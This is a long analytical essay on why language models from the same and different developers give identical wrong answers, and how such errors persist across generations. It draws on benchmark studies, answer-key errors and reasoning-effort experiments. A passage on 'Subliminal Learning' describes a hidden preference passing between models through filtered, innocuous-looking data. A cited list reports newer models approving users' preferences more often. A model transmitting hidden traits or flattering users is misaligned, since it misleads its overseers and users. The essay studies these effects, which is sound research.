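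In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How far this exceeds chance depends on what the 87% measures. If it is the share of pairs of failing models that match, choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, random choice would give 67% when two models fail and 100% when only one does.

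At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote was less accurate partly because it included weak models and partly because models agreed on wrong options.

### Whether a family matches more than strangers do

If the repeated 42 comes from a habit peculiar to one developer's models, those models should match each other more often than they match equally accurate models from other developers. In the studies that allow this comparison, the average difference is usually modest. The figures for Kim and colleagues are regression estimates for a pair of models with average accuracy.

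| Study | What the figure measures | Same family or developer | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Matching wrong options | 62% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Matching wrong options | 46% | 40% |
| Bugaud, image questions | Correlation of accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Liu, mathematics and science | Correlation of errors | 0.52 | 0.47 |

On Hugging Face, pairs that also shared a base architecture matched about 54% of the time. If they would otherwise have matched as often as unrelated pairs, roughly a quarter of their matches come from what they share. By the same calculation, the figure for two models from one company on Helm is about 4%. These figures are averages, and closely related models can match far more often, as the two Llama models with 97% agreement did.

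*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found a larger difference on questions about images. It compared 17 vision-language models from eight families by correlating each pair's accuracy from question to question, across 20,001 questions. The correlation of 0.67 within families therefore shows that related models tend to fail on the same questions, but not that they give the same wrong answers.

Bugaud's families also differ from the families in the invented case. Of the 15 pairs within a family, ten are among five Qwen2.5-VL models, and three of those five have 7 billion parameters each and differ in training. Another pair is one Molmo model given two different prompts. Such pairs probably raise the average within families. But Bugaud counts Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, two generations from Alibaba, as separate families, so some of his comparisons across families are between releases from one developer.

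In Liu's study, the difference between error correlation within a model family and across families comes almost entirely from one small test. Liu compared three Qwen3 models with a panel of four models from different developers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, error correlation was 0.66 within the family and 0.41 across families. On three of the other four tests, it was slightly higher across families, and the average over all four was about 0.49 for both groups.

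If models from other developers also answer 42, there is less reason to attribute the match to something specific to the base that A, B and C share. A training prior could still be responsible, because developers train on much of the same public text and may have taught their models the same habit.

Manrique and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that ability matters more than shared training, because their models cluster by ability. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the study's measure of agreement also counts right answers. Opus and Gemini scored 87% and 91%, so they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions. For Opus and the less accurate Sonnet, the minimum was only 67%. This measure would probably cluster models by ability even if models from one developer shared many mistakes.

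Correlations between forecast errors need similar care. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. However, subtracting the same outcome from all three forecasts can make their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

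A shared direction of error is more informative. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that the models' bias varied by topic in much the same way as human forecasters' bias had before ChatGPT appeared (r = 0.87). He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. The correlation is based on only five topics and falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053), but his explanation is plausible and would account for models from different developers sharing the same bias.

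### When the answer key is wrong

If the correct answer is 42 but the answer key lists 57, three models that answer 42 will all be marked wrong and appear to share an error. More reasoning will not remove this apparent error because the mistake is in the key, and better models will be marked wrong more consistently.

Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, but their answers usually spread over several options. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. On six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

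Seven questions are a tiny part of the test, and Bradley stresses that most keys are sound. But as models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of a test's four-option questions, and two models err independently with no preference among wrong options. If each model knows the right answer 60% of the time, they give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows it 95% of the time, that share rises to 87%, mostly because both gave the right answer to a question with a wrong key. Wrong keys may therefore account for part of the trend that Kim et al. and Goel et al. found, although neither study measured how much.

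Difficult tests are especially prone to wrong answer keys, because few people can check the answers. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published an update to FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. Even if only some of those errors affected the answer key, an answer repeatedly marked wrong on the old version could have been correct.

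Models can also fail the same question because it lacks necessary information, is badly written, or has a format that many of them respond to in the same way. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues found two about a resolution that the prompt did not include and one about a court ruling that came after the models' training. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to choose a concrete answer over options such as "none of the above", and none of the 15 models correctly answered a question on the composition of Congress that had such an option.

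### Six unanimous errors

Liu's July 2026 study examines unanimous errors one by one. Four models from different developers, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each answered the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond once. On six questions, the grading program marked all four answers as wrong and identical.

Liu set aside two of the six because the answers the models agreed on were correct, and the program had marked them wrong for differences in form. On a chemistry question, the answer key had "4.26; 8.52", and the models gave the same two pH values in a sentence. On a physics question, the key had "1, 2, 4", and the models answered "1, 2, and 4".

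In the other four cases, Liu found a shared convention or assumption:

- The models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1900 kJ per mole, and the key gave 11.44 kJ per gram.
- They linked an absorption line in the spectrum of a distant source to the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, its usual association. The key named cold atomic gas between the stars.
- They calculated 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator, where the key had 3,536.
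- They identified the right product of a reaction but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The first case may not be a chemistry error, since Liu describes the two figures as the same quantity in different units. In the accelerator question, the answers differ by a factor of √2, which fits Liu's explanation that all four models made the same assumption in setting up the calculation. Four separate arithmetic slips are unlikely to have produced the same number. But the assumption could come from textbooks that all the developers used, or from wording in the question that leads most solvers to make it. Since the four models come from different developers, a tendency specific to one model family can't explain any of these cases.

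The grading may have caused problems beyond the two false errors. The panel's most common answer was correct on only 37% of the GPQA questions. In Althoubi's test of the same questions, the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered 66% of them correctly on at least half of its attempts. Liu says that the program matched option letters on GPQA, but the answers in the six cases are free text. Perhaps the models did not see the options, or the program rejected other correct answers because of their form. The six cases are useful illustrations, but six in 198 is not a reliable estimate of how often these models share a misconception.

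Liu also reports that unanimous errors are close to absent in mathematics, with none on 530 problems. The study's own results do not fully support this. The rate is 0.4% on MATH-500, which would be two problems, and 4.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, compared with 3.0% on GPQA. Hard mathematics can evidently produce shared wrong answers too, or shared disagreements with a grading program.

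### Tasks on which models rarely agree

Models from different developers do not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a November 2026 test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source software packages for vulnerabilities, using the same framework. They reported 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

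Models answering a four-option question choose from the same short list, but in a code audit each model can report a few issues out of a great many, so even models with similar habits are likely to report mostly different issues. Echo also ran each model only once, and a second run of the same model might have produced a quite different list.

The figures also count findings rather than errors. If the 100 issues that only one model reported are real, the other two models missed the same vulnerability in each case. If many are false alarms, the models made different mistakes. Echo's automated tests confirmed 42 of the 55 findings they covered, but they left out findings rated medium or low. The audit can therefore suggest either diversity or shared blind spots, depending on which issues are real and whether one counts reports or omissions.

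How often models agree on a wrong answer also depends on the task. Liu had panels of different models vote on AIME 2024 answers and compared them with equally accurate panels made by sampling one model repeatedly. The mixed panels scored 12 to 17 points higher because their wrong answers varied more. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the advantage almost disappeared. A match on 42 is stronger evidence when wrong answers to similar questions usually vary, as they seem to on AIME 2024, than a match on a legal question where most failing models choose the same option.

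### From a match to a training prior

If wrong answers to such problems usually vary, the three identical answers in the invented case are unlikely to be unrelated slips. At least four other explanations remain. The models may share a habit specific to this family or one common to most developers' models, the problem's wording may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. If these four are equally likely at first, and each would produce three identical answers half the time, then each is still 25% likely after the match.

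To tell the explanations apart, the user needs evidence that they predict differently. Suppose two models from other developers also answer 42, and this has a 1% chance under a habit specific to the family but a 50% chance under each of the other three explanations. The probability of the family habit then drops below 1%. Suppose instead that both outside models answer 57, and this has an 80% chance under the family habit, 10% under either a common habit or misleading wording, and 5% under a wrong key. The probability of the family habit then rises to 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two answers from outside the family can be more informative than another 42 from within it. The outside models should be about as accurate as A, B and C and reason for about as long. Otherwise, they may answer 57 because they are better at such problems.

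A person who solves the problem independently can check the answer key. Giving the problem to several people would also show whether its wording is enough to produce 42. If they also answer 42, the models may have made the mistake on their own or learned the tendency from text that people wrote, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

Even a match within only one family doesn't have to come from the weights. The products may share a response path, as chorrocks suspected of the four GPT versions, or they may process images the same way before they reach the model. Either could also explain a match that persists from one release to the next, if these parts have not changed.

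To infer a training prior, the user needs evidence that the weights favour the answer before the model reasons through the details. Li and colleagues found such evidence for the car wash question by measuring the preference for walking when there was no reasoning trace. For the word problem, the user could change the numbers so that the correct answer is 61 and skipping the sentence gives 35. A model with a learned preference for 42 would still tend to give that answer. If all three models answer 35, they are probably still skipping the sentence, and any habit they learned is in how they read the problem.

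## Whether errors persist from one model generation to the next

In the invented case, model C gives the same wrong answer that model A gave two releases earlier. How surprising this is depends on how long such errors usually last.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, describes the broadest test so far. Researchers chose 50 widely cited traits of language models, published between late 2022 and late 2025, and put the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared in the newer models, and traits lasted about 16 months on average after publication. A tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematical problems lasted only about six weeks, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years. Three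 traits became stronger: newer models approve of users' preferences more often, favour their own texts over other writers' more strongly, and are worse at producing random numbers.

This analysis comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed, and its average is hard to interpret. If the average covers only traits that disappeared, it leaves out the most durable ones. A trait described in late 2025 had only about a year to disappear. Six weeks is very little time for a developer to read a paper and retrain a model, so the models without the overcomplicating habit were probably well into development when the paper came out.

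Developers can also train against widely cited traits, and the prompts that reveal these traits end up on the web, often with an explanation of the right answer. Neither happens with a wrong answer to one user's word problem, so that error may well last longer than 16 months.

A trait can also seem to disappear because the provider changed how it samples answers. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a reader-contributed list on the Alignment Forum, says Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to break down when a user tells it that its answer is wrong. The list's compiler could reproduce this only when sampling from the full range of possible next words, and many providers now exclude the unlikely ones.

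Finally, a trait is much broader than an identical wrong answer. A model can have the trait of inventing academic references even if it invents different ones each time, whereas the user in the hypothetical case saw the same number three times.

### An error that grew

In one of the better-documented cases of an error becoming more common, newer models overgeneralised research findings more often than older ones. *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (Inside Higher Ed, 2025) describes an analysis of almost 5,000 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. Summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to generalise beyond the results. GPT-4o's summaries were nine times as likely to do so, and Llama 3.3's were 39 times as likely. One summary turned the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into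 an endorsement of the drug as effective and safe.

If the 39-fold figure were a ratio of probabilities, fewer than 3% of the abstracts could have overgeneralised, so it may be a ratio of odds, which can be much larger. Either way, the direction is clear in both families. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness is part of the cause, because people may rate precise but complicated answers lower. If so, each new round of training on such ratings could strengthen the error, even if the developer started from a new base model. The models tested are now old, and the result doesn't show how current ones behave.

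### Errors that later versions fix

To see whether particular errors persist, researchers have to compare models question by question. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 four-option questions from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional knowledge. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first. For the questions that one model answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, Cacioli then counted how many another model answered correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

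| First model | Second model | Confident errors of the first | Second model correct | Second model still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | 100 |
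| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 135 | 47.4% | 71 |

R1 came out before V3.2, so the last row does not compare a model with a newer generation. R1, which was trained to reason at length, correctly answers nearly half of the questions that V3.2 confidently got wrong.

After one generation, 56 of Gemma's errors and 52 of Opus's remained. Gemma started with four times as many, so its errors seem to disappear much faster. But both families may be approaching a set of errors that no new release can fix, because the questions are very hard or have wrong answer keys.

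The three Opus rows suggest that an error that survives one release is more likely than others to survive the next. Opus 4.5 got 65% of the questions wrong that its predecessor had confidently gotten wrong, and Opus 4.7 got 62% of Opus 4.5's confident errors wrong. If every error had the same chance of surviving each step, about 32 of the original 80 would have remained in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 got 44 of them wrong, although Opus 4.5 may have answered some of these correctly. So a user who has already seen 42 from models A and B should be less surprised to see it from C.

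Some of the fixes are due to chance. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later, 1.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, about 22 of 1,500 answers would change between two runs of the same model. If half of those went from wrong to right, a rerun alone would fix about 11 errors, compared with the 28 that Opus 4.5 fixed.

Opus 4.5 was also less confident about the errors it kept, at 81 on average compared with 89 for Opus 4.1. Its confidence fell just as much on the questions it now got right. A general increase in caution explains both drops, so the lower confidence on errors doesn't show that the model was becoming less likely to repeat them.

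These figures don't show how often the wrong answer stayed the same. Opus 4.5 could have repeated its predecessor's choice on all 52 remaining questions or switched to another wrong option on many of them. Reasoning effort also varied, since some of the 33 models reason before answering even when not prompted to.

### The same wrong verdict for different reasons

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and a single changed detail made the other impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end of the beam rise by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge there shows it 2.84 mm lower. The models had to mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention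 that a problem might be faulty.

Newer models usually rejected many more of the impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven of the 30, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Opus 5.5 rejected all of them. Sonnet 5 rejected three, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected at least 27. Yang and Wang report two comparisons in which a newer version of a model rejected more problems than an older one. The newer version also rejected more when they counted only pairs whose solvable problem both versions had solved. Only one of the two differences appeared again when they repeated the tests.

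Three Anthropic models marked the impossible beam problem as solved, each for a different reason. Haiku 4.5 accepted the gauge reading and based its answer on it. Sonnet 5 considered what the reading implied and wrongly concluded that it confirmed the beam had stayed in contact with the bed. Fable 5.1 noticed the contradiction, ignored the gauge and solved the corrected problem. Someone who saw only the word "solved" would think the same error had persisted, although Fable 5.1 had understood the mechanics.

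Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems, but they mentioned the flaw in all 12 replies. Yang and Wang later let four models from one developer answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. The newer models' remaining errors therefore came partly from how they reported their conclusions. Similarly, two models could give the same wrong answer because of different mistakes, and only their reasoning traces might show the difference.

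### Habits that nobody corrects

Developers try to remove errors, so an error's disappearance is weak evidence of how long a habit lasts when nobody works against it. Questions without a wrong answer are useful for measuring this. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and to "pick a word" with no category. Each model answered all 96 prompts eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words.

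Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal,

s(a) = −log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is roughly the share of all other models' answers that are a. An answer with a 95% share scores 0.07 bits and one with a 1% share scores 6.6, so a low average means that a model mostly says what the others say.

Models' habits do not consistently strengthen from one release to the next. Across 58 models from six developers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 (p = 0.042) between release order and surprisal within each developer's line. But the lines mix large and small models, and a developer's latest release may belong to a smaller tier than the one before. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.42). GPT, Grok, the small Gemini models and the large Qwen models still became more conventional,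 while the large Claude models became less so.

Part of a trend across releases could also come from reasoning alone, if newer models reason more by default. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 of the models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with each model's usual reasoning setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Althoubi similarly found that wrong answers match more often when Qwen3 reasons. Parikh's questions have no correct answer, so the narrowing can't be explained by models converging on one.

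Models that share a base don't always give the same answers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base, and V3.2 had further training but no separate pretraining. Their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Part of this difference is noise, because V3.2 varies its answers a lot. It gave the same word all eight times in only seven categories, compared with 35 for V3-0324.

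Related models share some unusual answers. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar uncommon answers came from the same family. Parikh's simulation predicted 43 such models if models shared only a general tendency to give common or rare answers. Models therefore seem to inherit some particular words from their family, but the effect is modest.

### From below 1% to 62.7% in six months

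Sometimes a whole class of errors seems to disappear within months. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what each action does and what the goal is. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, although at least two people had solved every game without special training.

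The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Breakout and Pong. In one game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 saw bricks at the top and a paddle, took the central object for a ball and treated the game as Breakout. A correct move could also strengthen a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game while believing that a click would teleport its character, kept that belief in the second level and never recovered.

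These misreadings seem to come from expectations learned in training, since the training data included a great deal about Breakout and nothing about the new game. Models from two developers made them, so the cause is more likely web text common to both than something specific to one family.

Scores then rose quickly: ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup in September. These models have different weights from the earlier ones and probably reason for different lengths of time, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from training and how much from reasoning effort. Astra may no longer identify a game with bricks and a paddle as Breakout. Or it may still do so at first, test the idea with a move, and drop it when the game doesn't respond as Breakout would. Developers may also have trained their models on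 similar games after the benchmark came out.

The software around the model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day, with no new training, it scored 99.9% in a setup with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it as it plays. A better record of what it had already tried may have been enough to correct many of its remaining errors.

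### How an error could be handed down

If model C repeats A's error because of training, it could have acquired the error in several ways. The most direct is through the weights. Developers can build a new release by training an existing base model further, as DeepSeek did with V3.2, and any behavior the new training doesn't change will remain.

Itzhak and colleagues provide the best evidence that base models carry errors. They swapped the instruction data between two base models and found that the resulting biases depended more on the base than on the data. Comparing two finished models without this swap couldn't have shown where their biases came from, because such models differ in both base and instruction data. Repeating the instruction training with different random seeds changed the biases somewhat, but less than changing the base did. With only two bases, though, one unusual model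 could have produced the result.

Parikh measured OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Before any instruction training, the base model already ranked the most popular answer first among the usual candidates in 68% of the categories. Training on examples of good answers left that figure at 68% but raised the share of the model's actual answers that matched the most popular one from 23% to 54%. Much of this rise may come from the model learning to answer the question at all, but the results still suggest that pretraining set the preference and later training made the model act on it. One exception is "serendipity", which the base model never gave in 199 attempts but which was the most common answer, at 14%, after training on examples.

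A new base model pretrained from scratch can still reproduce an old error, because it learns from much of the same web text. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) explains why a better model might even learn human errors more thoroughly. In one of the paper's problems, a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and possibly other cards. The hand contains an ace. Most people conclude that it also contains a queen, which doesn't follow, because it could hold an ace, a king and a jack. According to the paper's theory, people reach this conclusion by the same steps that usually lead them to correct ones. A model that learns those steps from good reasoning would then learn the fallacy too.

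GPT-3 produced the predicted human fallacy on 18% of 61 such problems and GPT-4 on 34%, a difference of about ten problems. Correct answers rose only from 56% to 64%. When the researchers asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, GPT-4 accepted it hardly more often than GPT-3 had. These results date from March 2023, before models reasoned at length, and a few more lines of reasoning may be enough to solve the card problem.

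Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. For example, DeepSeek trained V3-0324 on the outputs of a related reasoning model. If model A's worked solutions regularly skip a certain kind of sentence, a model that learns from them may do the same. Filtering out solutions with wrong answers would remove many of these examples but keep those in which skipping the sentence didn't change the answer.

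Filtering may not be enough if the two models also share a base. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences with suspicious content and trained a second model, a copy of the same base, on the rest. Before this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal in about 12% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in more than 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one a small step towards the other's outputs, on any text, also moves its weights towards the other's. So if A and B started from the same base and B learned from text that A wrote, B could in principle pick up A's leaning towards 42 from text about something else. However, a preference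 for an animal is much simpler than a mistake in a word problem, so the two may not spread equally easily.

Some errors recur in each generation without being inherited. *Rare LLM behaviours* lists Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 as sceptical of dates in 2026 and later. Any model's training text ends before people start using the model, so each new release can develop this scepticism independently. The list also includes five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, that mention goblins and gremlins unusually often in their metaphors. That habit is harder to explain by the training method alone. A shared base model, reused training data or text from an earlier model could each have preserved it.

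### Inherited weights and outdated facts

In November 2026, Le tested what language models pass on to their successors when the correct answers change (*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*). Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. A small language model, OPT-125m, learned where they lived from sentences such as "X lives in Y". Between generations, each person had a fixed probability of moving, and the next model trained on a mixture of new text giving the current cities and text the previous model had written.

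In some lines, each new model continued from its predecessor's weights. In others, each new model started from the original pretrained weights, which contained nothing about these people. A comparison line trained only on fresh text. The table shows averages over generations 6 to 10, with 30% fresh text in the first two types of line.

| Line of models | Accuracy if nobody moves | Accuracy if 40% move each generation | Outdated answers if 40% move |
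|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits its predecessor's weights | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Restarts from the original weights | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Trains only on fresh text | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |

An outdated answer names a city where the person used to live, and some of these answers are random guesses that happen to match. By generations 6 to 10, the average person had lived in about three earlier cities, so a random wrong guess would name one of them about 6% of the time. Guessing therefore accounts for the whole 3% in the line with fresh text and more than half of the 8% in the restarted lines, but only four or five of the 21 percentage points in the inheriting lines. The difference between inheriting and restarting is thus larger than it appears from the raw figures.

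When Le raised the share of fresh text from 10% to 50%, the accuracy of the inheriting lines rose from 9% to 46%, but outdated answers stayed at about 20%. The fresh text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once, so it may not have overwritten what the model had learned about the people it rarely mentioned. Errors on a rare type of word problem could persist for the same reason.

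Inheriting weights still gave better accuracy, even when 40% of the people moved each generation. The weights preserved correct facts along with outdated ones. Developers therefore have a good reason to reuse a base model despite its errors.

The models that inherited weights also trained on their predecessors' text, so the 21% reflects both influences. Le ran each condition only three times, with a model of 125 million parameters that answered without reasoning. An outdated address is a factual error, which reasoning could hardly correct. The experiment shows that weights can carry a wrong answer through several generations, but not that they can carry a faulty way of reading a problem.

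### Records that would settle the question

None of these studies counts how often successive commercial models return the same wrong answer at the same level of effort. To count this, researchers would have to ask every release the same questions several times and record what each wrong answer was. They would also need to know which releases share a base model, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. DeepSeek is unusual in documenting it.

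Even a single product name may refer to different models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would score by giving the same answer for every number in an evenly mixed list. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to an early form of the test, which used only primes. They found far better performance on composite numbers and concluded that fine-tuning can change a model's usual response without changing what it can do. Similarly, a wrong answer may disappear in the next release because the model's usual response has changed, while the underlying weakness remains.

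Repeating old tests is also unrewarding work. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* says that nobody repeats some important safety research on the newest models, and suggests that one well-funded researcher could do it. In *Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (2026), the blog Machines Do It Better put a few deliberately easy questions to several generations of OpenAI models and published the answers and code. The newer models did better overall, with some exceptions.

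Cacioli's public data may offer the quickest first count of how often a newer Claude model chose the same wrong option as an older one. The data contain eight Claude models' answers to the same 1,500 questions. Each model answered each question only once, with its most likely words, and reasoning effort was not fixed. The count would not show whether more reasoning would have changed the wrong answers.

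## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

Between two releases, a developer usually changes the training data, the model's size, the post-training and the default reasoning effort, so comparing the releases can't show which change removed an error or why an error survived. In February 2026, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question ten times at the providers' default settings for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Training may have strengthened a habit of recommending walking for short distances, or the newer releases may have reasoned less by default. In an informal test by chorrocks, GPT-5.2 answered correctly with reasoning on, which hints at the second explanation.

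Wunderlich's results also show why a single attempt is not enough. Eleven models were right on the first attempt, but only five were right on all ten repeats. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first attempt and wrong on all ten repeats.

### More effort on the same weights

The most direct test is to run the same model, with its weights unchanged, at several levels of reasoning effort and sample many answers to each question at every level. Researchers should track how often the model gives the specific wrong answer learned in training, because accuracy can rise while that answer stays as common as before, if other errors become rarer.

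If the share of answers that are 42 holds steady or grows with reasoning effort, that points to a strong training prior. But a wrong answer key would produce the same result if 42 were the correct answer, because better reasoning would reach it more reliably. Someone therefore has to check the key first.

The test also fails if the model doesn't reason more at the higher settings. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels in July 2026. They gave it each of 18 dilemmas 40 times and counted the responses that included any reasoning.

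| Effort setting | Responses with reasoning, out of 720 |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 |
| Medium | 0 |
| High | 24 |
| Extra high | 81 |
| Maximum | 157 |

The model did not reason at low or medium effort, so comparing those two settings would not have shown the effect of reasoning. Even at the maximum setting, it reasoned on only 22% of attempts. If it always answered 42 without reasoning and always answered 57 with it, 42 would still make up 78% of the answers at that setting. A researcher who looked only at the totals could easily conclude that reasoning hardly helps.

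The dilemmas had no right answer, and the model had to reply with a single letter, which probably discouraged reasoning. With Korean prompts and thinking explicitly switched on, the same model reasoned on 492 of 720 attempts at maximum effort. Because the name of a setting doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasons, researchers need to record the reasoning tokens for each response.

Analysing only the responses with reasoning creates another problem, because the model reasons much more often on some questions than on others. At maximum effort, the older Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned in 32 of 40 attempts at one of the eighteen dilemmas and never reasoned on nine others, so responses with and without reasoning would come largely from different questions. Comparing the two kinds of response within each question helps, but a setting that forces the model to reason every time is better.

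Token limits can distort the result in the opposite direction. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B the car wash question with thinking on and off, under five sets of instructions. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help, and "walk" fell as low as 45% of answers under one set. But 31 of the responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, all responses finished, and the model answered "walk" on 85% to 100% of attempts under every set of instructions, with or without thinking.

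Over all five sets, that makes 95 of 100 sampled attempts without thinking and 89 of 100 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking may help somewhat, since nine of the study's ten "drive" answers came with it on. But too little reasoning does not explain the error well for this model and question, unless far longer traces would have changed the answer. Jo compared only two modes and did not extend the traces beyond the length the model produced.

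Researchers who use multiple-choice questions also need to shuffle the options and record the content of the chosen option, not just its letter. Won and colleagues swapped the order of the two options in half of their attempts. When they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash through software that left it little room to reason, it usually gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only four. A repeated answer of "B" may therefore reflect a preference for a letter, and more reasoning can remove that preference without correcting any belief about the question.

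### Conflict items and their controls

The car wash question spread on social media in February 2026. The user says they want to wash their car, then adds, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" This is a conflict item because the habit of walking short distances gives the wrong answer.

To find out why six of their seven open models preferred walking, Li and colleagues compared the question with a control about going to a coffee shop, where walking is right for short distances. For each distance d, they calculated

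s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. If the need to bring the car governed the decision, s would be negative at every distance. If it were only one consideration among others, the two curves would have the same shape and differ by a constant δ:

s_conflict(d) ≈ s_control(d) + δ.

All seven models fitted the second pattern. Distance affected the car wash decision much as it affected the coffee decision, with correlations between the curves of 0.80 to 0.97.

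The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question, but its curve also had the same shape as its control. Its preference for walking is weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, with odds of about 2.5 to 1 (s = 0.9). The need for the car lowers s by about 2.5, enough to make driving the preferred answer at every distance. Someone who tested only the conflict item would have concluded that the model noticed something the others missed.

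When Wunderlich tested GPT-OSS-120B, it chose driving only once in ten attempts. Wunderlich used a shorter distance and different wording, and asked the model to explain its choice, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The result does show that a preference measured before any reasoning may not match the answer a user gets.

For models that only return text, Li and colleagues use a simpler measure. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the option that the hidden condition requires, such as driving, when the condition applies. Let p_R be how often it chooses the same option after a small edit removes the condition. Selectivity is the difference:

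S = p_A − p_R.

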